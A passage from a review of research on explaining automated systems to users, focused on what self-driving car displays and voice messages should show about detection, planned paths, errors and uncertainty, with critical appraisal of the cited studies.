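| How to be that | What would have stopped it braking? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How much lighter could the shadow be before it stopped braking? | A rule that covers similar cases |

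They then interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM about what their users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Others concerned how the system would change over time, or what had happened to other users. "Why" and "why not" questions often ranked highest, and people tended to ask them after something unexpected happened. One designer complained that LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to the trousers' boot cut, but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

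Performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a technical background. The designers doubted that people could interpret accuracy figures and preferred to tell them what kinds of mistakes to expect. "What if" questions were rare too, but few products could answer them, so users may not have thought to ask. Liao and colleagues note that they interviewed designers at one company, not users. Even an accurate count of users' questions might not reliably show what they need to know. For example, a passenger needs to know when the car fails to be able to predict what it will do, even if she never asks.

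In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) developed the question bank into a full procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They tried the procedure on software that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Questions suit users who have time to ask them. For people who supervise a machine while it acts, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information into three levels, based on the three levels in Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness.

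- Level 1 covers what the system is doing and intends to do: "Braking for an object ahead."
- Level 2 covers its reasons and constraints: "The object is in this lane, and the next lane is occupied."
- Level 3 covers what it predicts, and how sure it is: "Slowing to 40 km/h, then speeding up after the overpass."

A display does not have to include every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Like Liao and Vaughan, they want transparency to lower users' trust when a system is unreliable.

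*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test of the model with a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four versions of its display. With all three levels, they understood the robot's reasons better than with levels 1 and 2, and they predicted its future state better than with level 1 alone or levels 1 and 2. They reported no extra workload. Marking how uncertain the information was brought no further benefit.

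This controlled experiment measured prediction, so it is more relevant here than most of the evidence for design principles. However, the level 3 display included the robot's forecasts, so participants could do well by remembering what they had just seen. That is good situation awareness, which is valuable while the display is on, but it doesn't show that participants had learned how the robot behaves and could predict its actions in a new situation without help.

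### How much to explain

The same article reviews other experiments on such displays. Mercado and colleagues found that people performed better as an agent that suggested plans became more transparent, and their workload did not rise. Helldin and colleagues found that people classified targets more accurately when they could see how reliable the sensors were, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that performance consistently improved with transparency in their own simulations. The evidence is limited, though. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found only five studies that had compared different levels of transparency.

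Eiband and colleagues collected evidence that detailed explanations can have drawbacks. Herlocker and colleagues found that overly complex explanations could make people less willing to accept a recommender system, and Schaffer and colleagues found that a full account of a recommender's reasoning reduced users' confidence and enjoyment. In Pu and Chen's research, people were satisfied with a short explanation for a book or film but wanted more detail for a car or a house. A designer at IBM reported that doctors cared most about avoiding disruption to their workflow, and that every added explanation made this harder.

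These findings conflict less than they seem to, because many of the studies that found detail helpful measured understanding or performance, while those that found it unhelpful mostly measured acceptance and enjoyment. A longer explanation could easily improve understanding and performance but reduce acceptance and enjoyment. A designer might reasonably put enjoyment first in a music app. In a car that may need its driver to take over, understanding matters more, but so does distraction, because reading an explanation takes the driver's eyes off the road.

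Revealing detail in steps may avoid part of this conflict. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. It found that people who could open the details step by step took in much more than those who read summaries, with a similar mental load. When the same details appeared all at once, people did not consistently critique the system better than those given only a summary. Many preferred summaries because they found them comfortable, but that preference does not show that the summaries told them enough.

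But users have to notice that more detail is available. Several people who tested the Freeletics prototypes overlooked the buttons that led to it.

### When to explain

An explanation given before a car acts lets a passenger brace herself or take over, if she has time to absorb it. She has more time to read an explanation given afterwards, but it can help her only on later occasions. The car can therefore show a few words or a symbol before it brakes, and give the reasons later, when the road is quiet.

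Designers must also decide which actions need explaining. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose that a car should give an explanation when it does something the driver doesn't expect, or when something on the road confuses her, such as a mattress on a motorway. They would also use cameras to track where she is looking. When the car slows for a pedestrian, a message could prevent an accident if she hasn't seen him, but only adds to her mental load if she has. A commuter who has felt the car brake at the same overpass for a month would get fewer messages than a new passenger.

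Miller found that people seek explanations for what surprises them. Rakotonirainy and colleagues call their framework preliminary and have not yet tested their explanations on passengers. Eye tracking can show that a driver looked at a pedestrian, but not that she realised he was about to cross.

Surprise also comes too late to correct some false beliefs. Suppose a driver wrongly believes that her car can detect a lorry parked across the road. Nothing contradicts her until she meets one, so a system that explains only surprising events won't warn her in time. Designers need to explain dangerous limits in advance, even to people who feel no need for an explanation.

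### Explanation as a design process

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) treat these choices as parts of one design problem. They recommend that designers decide who needs an explanation, then what it should cover, then how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. They suggest whole-system explanations mainly for developers and validators, and single-decision explanations for operators and subjects.

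This advice is doubtful for operators, because a doctor cannot learn from an explanation of one scan which patients the classifier tends to get wrong. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their process with an imagined case, so they have no results that could show whether the advice works for operators.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the quality of an explanation depends on the recipient, their goal and the situation. It warns that too much or too little detail can do harm, and that people easily confuse the reasons for a system's decision with facts about the world. For example, a true answer to "Why did the system refuse me credit?" may be a false answer to "Why am I not creditworthy?"

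They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. But if that model is wrong, an explanation that fits it too neatly may leave the error in place. To improve the model, the explanation has to contradict part of it and make clear why.

The principles differ widely in how much evidence supports them:

| Principle | Main support |
|---|---|
| Contrast the event with what the user expected, and give few causes | Experiments on how people reason about everyday events |
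| Put completeness before soundness | One experiment with 17 people |
| Show the action, the reason and the forecast | Controlled experiments, several by the group that devised the model |
| Reveal detail in steps | An experiment on explanations of training data |
| Explain where users' beliefs differ from the experts' account | One design project, without a comparison group |
| Start from users' questions | Interviews with 20 designers and other product staff |
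| Explain when behaviour contradicts expectation | Research on when people seek explanations; the proposed system for cars is untested |
| Choose the type of explanation by the user's role | The authors' judgement |

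## What should a self-driving car show of what it has detected?

What a self-driving car's screen can show depends on how the software turns sensor data into steering and braking.

### From sensor data to a planned path

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, describe three stages that engineers commonly distinguish. In perception, the software combines data from cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and maps to work out which objects are nearby and where they are. In prediction, it estimates what each of them will do next. In planning, it chooses a path for the car that fits those estimates. A screen can draw something from each stage:

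| Stage | What a screen can draw | What it might draw at the overpass |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | A box, outline or figure where each object is | A block in the lane ahead |
| **Prediction** | Arrows in front of other cars, or a symbol above a pedestrian who may cross | Nothing, since a stationary block should stay where it is |
| **Planning** | A coloured line along the car's intended path | A line that stops short of the block |

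A mistake at one stage carries through to the next. If the software classifies a shadow as an object, braking is the right plan given that classification. A passenger who sees a block on the screen and an empty road through the windscreen can tell that perception went wrong. If the screen shows only the planned path, she learns that the car is about to stop but not why.

Some newer driving models plan a path directly from camera images, without first producing a list of objects. Designers can add a separate component that detects objects to show on the screen, but those objects may not be the ones that affected the path.

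### What the picture leaves out

Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Waymo's head of design from about 2019, describes the early passenger screens in Waymo's driverless taxis. The screens drew pedestrians and cyclists from the lidar's laser points, so that riders could see the people's arms and legs move. The designers tried the same for other cars, but the lasers reflect only off surfaces that face the sensor, so the cars looked half-finished. The designers worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, and they switched to flat blue rectangles, which showed less accurately what the lidar had measured.

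*Why Waymo Is Pouring Money Into Its Driverless Car UX Design* (Link, 2020) reports that the designers also left out the numbers for each object's predicted speed and path, because the full picture can overwhelm new riders. Waymo maps lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks before its cars start work in an area, so some of what the screen shows, such as a crosswalk, may come from the stored map rather than the sensors.

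One early feature could even have given riders a false idea of how the car works. Fortune (2017) reported that as the car prepared to turn right, the view on the screen swung left to signal that the car was checking for oncoming traffic. But the car's sensors cover every direction at once, so it doesn't have to look one way at a time as a human driver does.

The main risk of showing only some detected objects is that passengers misinterpret an object's absence from the screen. Suppose a ladder is lying in the lane and the screen shows an empty road. The software may have missed the ladder, or it may be about to steer around it but have no icon for ladders. The passenger can't tell which. If the screen also shows the planned path, and the path bends around the ladder, she knows the software has taken the ladder into account. If the path runs straight on, she may have good reason to worry,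 but the car might also be high enough to pass over the ladder safely.

Colley and colleagues wanted their display to mark every object that matters for driving, because they assumed people would think the car had missed any object left unmarked. A display can also draw a plain block for anything the software detects but can't classify. Passengers also need to know which kinds of object the screen never shows.

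### Saying how or why the car acts

An influential early experiment used voice messages instead of pictures. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator that braked by itself in emergencies, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The students did the rest of the driving. About a second before the car braked, they heard one of three messages or nothing:

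- **How:** "Car is braking."
- **Why:** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

Students who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable than those who didn't. The researchers also compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, but only the number of times students ran over the edge of the road differed significantly. Students who heard only "Car is braking" did this most, 2.81 times on average, and those who heard both that message and the reason did it least, 1.06 times. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering.

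This study gives only limited support to the idea that cars should give reasons, though people often cite it as evidence for that. Adding a reason made no difference to students' driving when they heard no "how" message. The study also used six measures, so there is a fair chance that one would differ by luck.

Koo and colleagues report that hearing both parts made students more anxious. But higher scores on their scale are supposed to mean more positive feelings, and the students who heard both parts scored highest, so either the description of the scale or the conclusion is backwards.

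The study also didn't test whether students could predict when the car would brake in new situations.

### Which parts of the picture people want

In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) looked for the parts of a display that best explain surprising behaviour. They used the design process that Eiband and colleagues had developed for the fitness app. In eight interviews, experts described how self-driving cars work. One thought a model of the surroundings would be enough for most users, and path planning was too complex for them.

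Sixteen people then rode in a simulator while watching a video, as passengers might. In one scene, the car slowed in a forest because of a deer behind a tree. In another, it stopped at a green light because it had received a message about an approaching emergency vehicle. After each scene, participants said what they thought had happened, then saw an explanation with nine removable layers, including detected objects, their predicted movement, the car's route and the range of its sensors. They removed the layers they didn't need and described the scene again.

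Participants found the detected objects and their predicted motion most important, and they chose the symbols for individual sensors least often. Their understanding of the scenes improved significantly after the explanation.

That improvement is weak evidence for the display, because the study had no comparison group and the explanation contained the answer to the question. For example, participants who had just seen a picture of a deer could report that there was a deer. The participants' choices are more informative, because they show which layers people used to make sense of an event that had puzzled them.

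Participants saw the display after the event, when they had plenty of time. Other research suggests that late explanations do little to increase trust. Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a University of Michigan study in which drivers used a simulator with a talking car. Lionel Robert, a researcher at the university, told DBusiness that explanations increased trust only if people heard them before the car acted. Colley and colleagues cite Schneider and others, who found that explanations on a windscreen improved passengers' experience, but further explanations in a phone app afterwards added nothing. A late explanation could still improve a passenger's understanding.

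### When more of the picture made people think less of the car

In 2021, Colley had already tested a simulated windscreen that coloured in the objects the software recognised. People felt more aware of the situation and rated the car's recognition more highly, but they didn't trust the car more, and their mental workload stayed about the same.

The 2022 study compared all three stages. The researchers filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, in Germany, and made eight versions of the video, one for each combination of three visual layers. The perception layer coloured people red, vehicles blue and signs yellow. The prediction layer drew arrows in front of other vehicles and put a circle above each pedestrian. The circle's colour showed whether the software predicted that the person would cross. The planning layer drew similar arrows for the car's own path. Each of 216 people in the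 United States watched one version online and imagined being a passenger.

The drive was identical in every version, but people judged it differently:

| Layer | What people rated | Without the layer | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Mental workload, out of 20 | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Predictions | "Recognises all pedestrians", out of 7 | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Predictions | "Recognises all vehicles", out of 7 | 5.73 | 5.02 |
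| Predictions | Too much on the display, out of 7 | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Planned path | Trust, out of 5 | 3.54 | 3.11 |

None of the layers significantly changed how understandable people rated the car or how clear they rated its next action, and they did not have to predict what the car would do.

One result suggested that layers work better together. People found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when the display showed only the planned path than when there was no display. When the display also showed detected objects, the path made the reasons clearer. The effect was small, and the researchers tested many combinations, but the result is plausible because it is hard to tell why a path swerves without seeing what it avoids.

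### Do people trust the car too much?

Colley and colleagues conclude that their participants trusted self-driving cars too much. Hardly any version of the video got better ratings than the one without a display. The researchers suggest that people who saw no display may either have already trusted the car about the right amount or have trusted it without understanding it. Participants reported only moderate interest in self-driving cars, so the researchers thought it unlikely that they knew enough to judge well. The displays also revealed real flaws in the software, such as flickering outlines and wrong guesses about pedestrians, and ratings fell when people could see these flaws.

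The full statement that people rated, that the car recognises all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, supports this conclusion. No car does this, so an average agreement of 5.65 out of 7 is too high, and 4.51 is closer to the truth.

But to show that people trust a car too much, you need to know how reliable it is, and this car didn't exist. The researchers filmed the drive on a phone from the passenger seat, ran the recognition software on the recording afterwards, and drew the vehicles' paths by hand. A real self-driving car would have had lidar and radar as well, and might have recognised more.

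Judging by the ratings, people also don't seem to have been learning about specific weaknesses. The perception layer showed directly which pedestrians the software had recognised, yet it didn't significantly affect how many pedestrians people thought the car recognised, while the prediction layer did. People who saw predictions also gave the car lower marks for steering, although the steering was the same in every video. The researchers mention the halo effect, in which one bad impression spreads to unrelated qualities. If that is what happened, a cluttered display could make people think less of a car with excellent software.

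A better test would show one group accurate predictions and another group poor ones, in the same style. If the display helps people judge the software, only the second group should lose confidence in it. If both lose confidence equally, the display is putting people off without helping them judge the software.

Colley and colleagues still recommend showing all three layers and letting users switch them off, arguing that the extra information had no significant drawbacks. This is hard to reconcile with the higher workload and lower trust they found, although lower trust would be an improvement if people had trusted the car too much.

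Wiegand's participants, who valued predictions, had just seen the car do something odd, and one predicted movement explained it. Colley's participants, who found predictions tiring, watched symbols hover over everyone on a crowded street while the car did nothing unusual. Both results would make sense if predictions help when they explain a change in the car's behaviour and are tiring otherwise. If so, a reasonable design would show nearby road users and the planned path all the time, and add a prediction only for an object that makes the car slow down or change course, though neither study tested this.

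### Letting software tune the display

People differ in how much they want to see, so a single design may not suit everyone. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, let software adjust the display to each person. Sixteen settings controlled which layers appeared and how large or transparent they were. The procedure went like this:

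1. The participant watched a 33-second simulated drive with one version of the display.
2. She rated it for qualities such as trust, perceived safety, mental workload and appearance.
3. The software used all her ratings so far to choose the next version.
4. She repeated this 10 or 15 times on the first day, then rated the final version on a longer drive.

Other participants used a display designed by experts, designed their own, or had none. On the next two days, the software continued to adjust the display for some people and left it unchanged for others. Seventy-four people took part online.

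Average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days among people whose displays the software kept adjusting. Their rating of how predictable the car was rose from 4.1 to 4.7 out of 5, and their workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. People whose displays stayed the same found them less useful and less attractive as the days went on. The final designs still varied a lot from person to person, so the software hadn't found one display that everyone liked.

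These numbers show that the software can find displays people like, but not that those displays help people understand the car. The researchers measured "predictability" by whether people agreed with statements about the car, not by whether they predicted its actions correctly. The software was also designed to raise most of the ratings that the researchers used to judge it. The comparisons between designs over the three days left out the people who saw no display, so they can't show that a tuned display is better than none. The researchers also say that some of the improvement probably came from novelty and practice.

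This approach is also risky because people in the 2022 study gave better ratings when they couldn't see the predictions. Software that optimizes for the highest ratings might therefore hide the predictions, even if they would have warned the passenger about a real weakness. The 2026 paper misses part of this problem because it describes the 2022 study as finding that the planned path increased trust, when the 2022 paper reports the opposite.

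Studies of real vehicles on real roads have been more encouraging. The 2026 paper cites two from 2023, by Flohr and others and by Kim and others, which found that showing detected objects and the planned path made the display more useful and improved passengers' experience.

### Passengers who cannot see the screen

A sighted passenger can check whether the car has missed something by comparing the screen with the view through the window. What a blind passenger hears matters more because she can't make that check.

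Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, took 16 blind and low-vision people on the road in a van whose human driver behaved like an automated system. Most studies of this kind use simulators, which leave out many of the sounds and movements that blind passengers rely on. The participants began with a lot of faith in self-driving cars but wanted information during the ride to build trust, preferably as speech. After the ride, they tried objects that imitated touch signals such as vibration, warmth and resistance. These often failed to convey a clear meaning or anything the passenger could act on. Ranjbar and others had earlier found that people needed considerable effort just to memorise vibration patterns.

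In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) tested three amounts of auditory information from a self-driving car with 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. Each person watched or listened to three videos of the same simulated ride. One had only safety-related sounds. Another added sounds and speech about the car's manoeuvres and the route, such as a warning that a road closure would delay arrival by a minute. The fullest version also described sights along the way and the surroundings at the destination.

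Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the least information, 3.97 with the middle amount and 3.94 with the most. Participants with visual impairments found the middle version more practical than the fullest one. The researchers conclude that the middle amount was about enough. That may be true on average, but there were only 12 visually impaired participants, ranging from moderate impairment to blindness, and their preferences varied a lot. One blind participant wanted much more information, including the car's speed and how much of the journey was left, and particularly valued the description of the destination. Another wanted to turn the sightseeing information off.

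Omissions cause the same problem in sound as in pictures. One sighted participant said the alerts increased their anxiety, because a pedestrian who appeared without an immediate alert might be one the car had missed. Blind passengers wouldn't notice the missing alert, so they could keep believing that the car announces everyone it detects. They need to know in advance which events trigger an alert.

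### Screens in service in 2026

Waymo's older screens gave short reasons as well as pictures. When the car waited at a crosswalk, the screen showed the message "yielding to pedestrians" and lit up the crosswalk, Fortune reported. The car used sound sparingly, for instance when it braked suddenly for something the passenger couldn't see. Waymo (2018) said riders tended to relax quickly as they followed the screen. This is a company's account of how its customers felt, and isn't evidence that they understood the car any better.

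Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, published in July 2026, introduced the company's first major redesign of its in-car screens in years. The Ojai, a new electric van, has three screens that can show different things depending on where people sit. One passenger might have the full controls while the other screens show the trip's progress. A setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and shows only minimal trip information. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported that all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use the vans by 19 August. Garcia (2026), in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*, reported that the vans run alongside the older Jaguars in that city.

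Waymo's announcement covers trip information, music and cabin controls, but not whether the new screens still show the road users the car has detected. Calm Mode suits a passenger who wants to rest and has no driving to do, but it removes most of what she could use to learn how the car behaves.

Tesla's Cybercab is a robotaxi with no steering wheel or mirrors. In October, *坐无后视镜的特斯拉Cybercab心里发慌？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that passengers could see camera images only on arrival. The screen then showed views to the left, right and rear so that they could check for cyclists and traffic before opening a door. A Tesla engineer said the company was developing a way to call up the cameras during the ride. Ten days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Cybercab Gets a Rear Camera View for Passengers* (2026) reported that Tesla had added a rear view, but its only source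 was a post on X.

A passenger who sees a cyclist in the rear camera image can't tell from it whether the software has detected the cyclist. Waymo's early drawings showed what the software had detected but not what it had missed. Marking detected objects on the camera image would let passengers compare what the software has detected with what is there.

Tesla has a new display called Reality View for people who drive its cars themselves. DaSilva (2026) objects in the headline *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* that the display competes with the road for the driver's attention. This matters much more for someone who has to supervise the car than for a robotaxi passenger.

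The Ojai also has a voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini, but it can't look up why the car just braked. Waymo states that the assistant runs separately from the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data. It can adjust the air conditioning, answer questions about the journey and explain how Waymo works in general. It could also tell a passenger what usually makes these cars brake, which might help her predict what they will do on later trips.

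## Should a display reveal the system's errors and doubts?

A car that displays in detail what its software detects will sometimes display a mistake. Suppose the screen labels the van ahead as a bus. The mistake is harmless because the car would keep its distance from either, but a passenger who notices it may spend the rest of the trip wondering what else the software gets wrong. If the screen showed only "vehicle", she wouldn't see the mistake. But she also wouldn't see it if the software often confused vans and buses, and she might then trust the car more than it deserves.

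Omeiza and colleagues call this the transparency paradox. They tested it in the driving-simulator study for which they adapted their explanation software.

### Vague and specific explanations

The 39 participants sat in a driving seat and wore virtual-reality headsets. Each took three rides of about four minutes through the same simulated city, while a voice announced other road users and gave reasons for the car's actions. The order of the rides varied from person to person.

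- On the vague ride, the voice called pedestrians "road users", traffic lights "traffic signs" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". Passengers had no way to notice a recognition error.
- On the specific ride with few errors, one of 22 announcements was wrong: the voice called a car a van. The researchers based this error rate, about 5%, on published results for real recognition software.
- On the specific ride with many errors, 12 of 24 announcements were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist, or gave a switched-off traffic light as the reason for moving when the light was green.

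The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Passengers pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and afterwards rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

| Average | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
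| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt significantly less safe on the ride with many errors than on the ride with few, and more anxious than on either of the other rides. They wanted to take over more with many errors than with vague explanations, but not significantly more than with few errors. The researchers reported no significant difference in any of the three ratings between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with few errors.

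In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Omeiza and colleagues write that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were few, and that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety. But the averages were 4.93 and 4.89, and their test found no significant difference. In the abstract published in 2025, they claim only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer. In both versions, they conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the software makes few errors, although nobody asked the passengers to choose.

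At a realistic error rate, then, specific explanations had no clear drawback, although thirty-nine people are too few to rule out a small effect, and calling a car a van is a very mild mistake. But passengers were much calmer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were wrong half the time. The vague explanations would have been the same however many objects the software had misclassified, so a manufacturer with poor software could calm its passengers by making the explanations less specific. One participant wrote that general terms made the vehicle seem to understand its surroundings better. However, six found the vague explanations unintelligible, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

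An explanation may reassure people even if it contains no information. Omeiza and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Eiband and others found that placebo explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but not the content, as in "The car braked because braking was necessary". A company that tests explanations only by asking passengers how safe they feel could therefore choose empty ones, which are easy to produce and never wrong.

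### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) measured how wrong explanations affect people's opinion of a car that drives correctly. In the study, 232 people in the United States watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, in which a car dealt with hazards such as erratic drivers or a wet road. Each person saw nine scenes, with three versions of the explanation for each. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong action, "merging right".

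| Average | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The car drove identically in all three versions, but people's confidence in its driving fell by almost half. The drop surprised the researchers, and it resembles the halo effect that Colley and colleagues suspected when people rated a car's steering lower after seeing a display they disliked.

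But the participants may have been reasoning well. If a car announces that it is merging right while it brakes, something is faulty, but a passenger can't tell whether it's the driving software or only the software that writes the explanations. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the two systems, so that passengers can see that the car still drives properly. They acknowledge that separate indicators could mislead people if the systems are connected.

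A wrong reason did far more damage here than one wrong announcement in 22 did in the simulator, probably because each drive was so short that the passenger had only the wrong explanation to judge by. People also saw the same scene three times with different explanations, which made the mistakes easy to spot. The study had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Kaufman and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to deploy explanations only when confident that they are accurate, and perhaps to leave them out otherwise.

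The kind of mistake also affected people's confidence in the car's driving. Their confidence was about half a point lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if carried out than when it would only have led to a wrong turn.

Even when the explanation was correct, people were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they considered dangerous. They were more willing in scenes they considered difficult, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes and less in dangerous ones. The smaller reduction in dangerous scenes is surprising. People may already have been so wary in those scenes that a wrong reason made little difference. The result may also be a statistical accident, because the study had only 24 usable scenes and most of the dangerous ones were also difficult.

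People who considered themselves knowledgeable about self-driving cars gave higher ratings on average for comfort, satisfaction and confidence. They also trusted such cars more to begin with, so the higher ratings may not be due to knowledge. The researchers didn't test whether these people actually knew more.

After 27 drives, most of them with wrong explanations, people's general trust in self-driving cars had hardly changed, but they were less likely to agree that they understood why such cars make their decisions. This may be the most important harm to a passenger trying to form a mental model, although the study measured only how well people felt they understood.

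Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, concludes more broadly that cars should adapt their explanations to the situation and the person. That is plausible, but the error study didn't compare adapted explanations with fixed ones.

People in both studies could check the explanations against the road in front of them, but many users of AI can't make such a check. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and others, who found that non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. A patient who reads a wrong explanation of his scan may therefore find it as reassuring as a correct one.

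### Displays of uncertainty

A car's software can often estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and a display can show that estimate before a mistake happens. The car can't label its mistakes as it makes them, because if the software could detect that the dark patch under the overpass was only a shadow, it wouldn't have classified it as an object.

*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes two early displays of this kind, both from 2013. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a simple drawing of an uncertain face whenever the situation was unclear to the automation. Drivers who saw it kept a longer time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the automation could cope. Drivers who saw the bars spent more time on other tasks and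 less time watching the road, but took over faster when they had to.

In Helldin's study, drivers who saw the bars also trusted the automation less than drivers who didn't. Lower trust can be more accurate. Suppose the automation can handle 60% of the situations on a snowy road, but drivers trust it as if it could handle 90%. A display that lowers that figure to 65% makes their trust more accurate. Drivers who trust the car less are also more likely to expect to take over, which may be why those who saw the bars reacted faster.

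Lower trust isn't enough, because a driver who distrusted the car everywhere would watch the road all the time and gain nothing from the automation. Helldin's drivers looked away from the road more. They seem to have used the bars to decide when to pay attention, which is how calibrated trust should work. The danger is that they may have come to depend on the bars for warning of every problem.

Kunze and colleagues tested more directly whether drivers' trust changes with the conditions. Thirty-four people sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 metres to about 90. The researchers told everyone that the automation could fail. For half the drivers, the instrument panel showed a beating heart. It beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and 140 in thick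 fog, and the screen flashed red when the rate rose. Near the end, in thick fog, the car signalled the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

During the drive, the researchers asked people to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely at that moment. Only the drivers shown the heartbeat lowered their trust as the fog thickened. They also shifted their attention from the tablet to the road, and when the researchers paused the simulation to ask about the surrounding traffic, they answered more questions correctly. When they took over, their minimum time to collision was 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They didn't touch the controls significantly sooner, so their advantage probably came from already knowing what was around them.

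The other drivers could see the fog through the windscreen but apparently didn't take into account that it made the car less reliable. The heartbeat may have helped to fill this gap in drivers' mental models. Kunze and colleagues didn't test whether drivers would still be wary in fog once the heartbeat was switched off.

They borrow the term resolution from Lee and See (2004). It means how well trust distinguishes between situations in which a system is more and less capable. The heartbeat clearly improved resolution. We don't know whether it also brought trust to the right level in each situation, because the simulated car had no measured failure rate in each kind of fog to compare with the drivers' percentages.

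The display took effort to use. Drivers spent about 12% of their viewing time on it before the takeover, completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and complained about having to keep checking it. But they reported no more frustration than the other group, and their own heart rates were no higher, so the reminder that the car could fail doesn't seem to have frightened them. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze later developed a display that drivers could notice without looking straight at it. Omeiza and colleagues report that this display reduced workload and improved takeovers.

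All these benefits depend on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. In the fog study, the researchers set the heartbeat directly from the visibility, and the only failure came when the heartbeat was at its fastest. Real estimates are less reliable. Suppose a car passes under 1,000 overpasses and brakes unnecessarily at 10 of them, and the display warns the driver before 9 of those 10 but also before 91 of the others. Of its 100 warnings, 91 are false alarms, so the driver may well learn to ignore them. At the tenth failure, the software is confident that the overpass's shadow is an object, so the display gives no warning, and a driver who has come to rely on it may be less prepared than one who never had it.

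People can find a system's estimates unpleasant to watch even when the estimates are good. Jansen, Colley and colleagues showed 50 people videos of commutes twice a day for three days, with the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and vehicles drawn into the scene. People had mixed reactions when the software detected pedestrians inconsistently or kept changing its predictions of what they would do.

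### What passengers, drivers and remote operators need

How much of this information is useful depends on what a person can do with it.

| Person | What she can do | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger without controls | Decide whether to ride, ask for help or ask the car to stop | How safe the service is, and any doubt that changes the trip |
| Supervising driver | Watch the road and take over within seconds | When the automation is becoming less reliable, and where to look |
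| Remote operator | Give a stranded car instructions or take control of it | What the car detected, how certain the software is, and what it plans to do |

The case for showing uncertainty is strongest for the supervising driver, because she is responsible for what happens next and because the experiments by Beller, Helldin and Kunze and their colleagues all tested people in her position. A misclassified van matters to her only if it might lead to a wrong manoeuvre, so a general warning that gives her time to look up is more useful than a list of errors.

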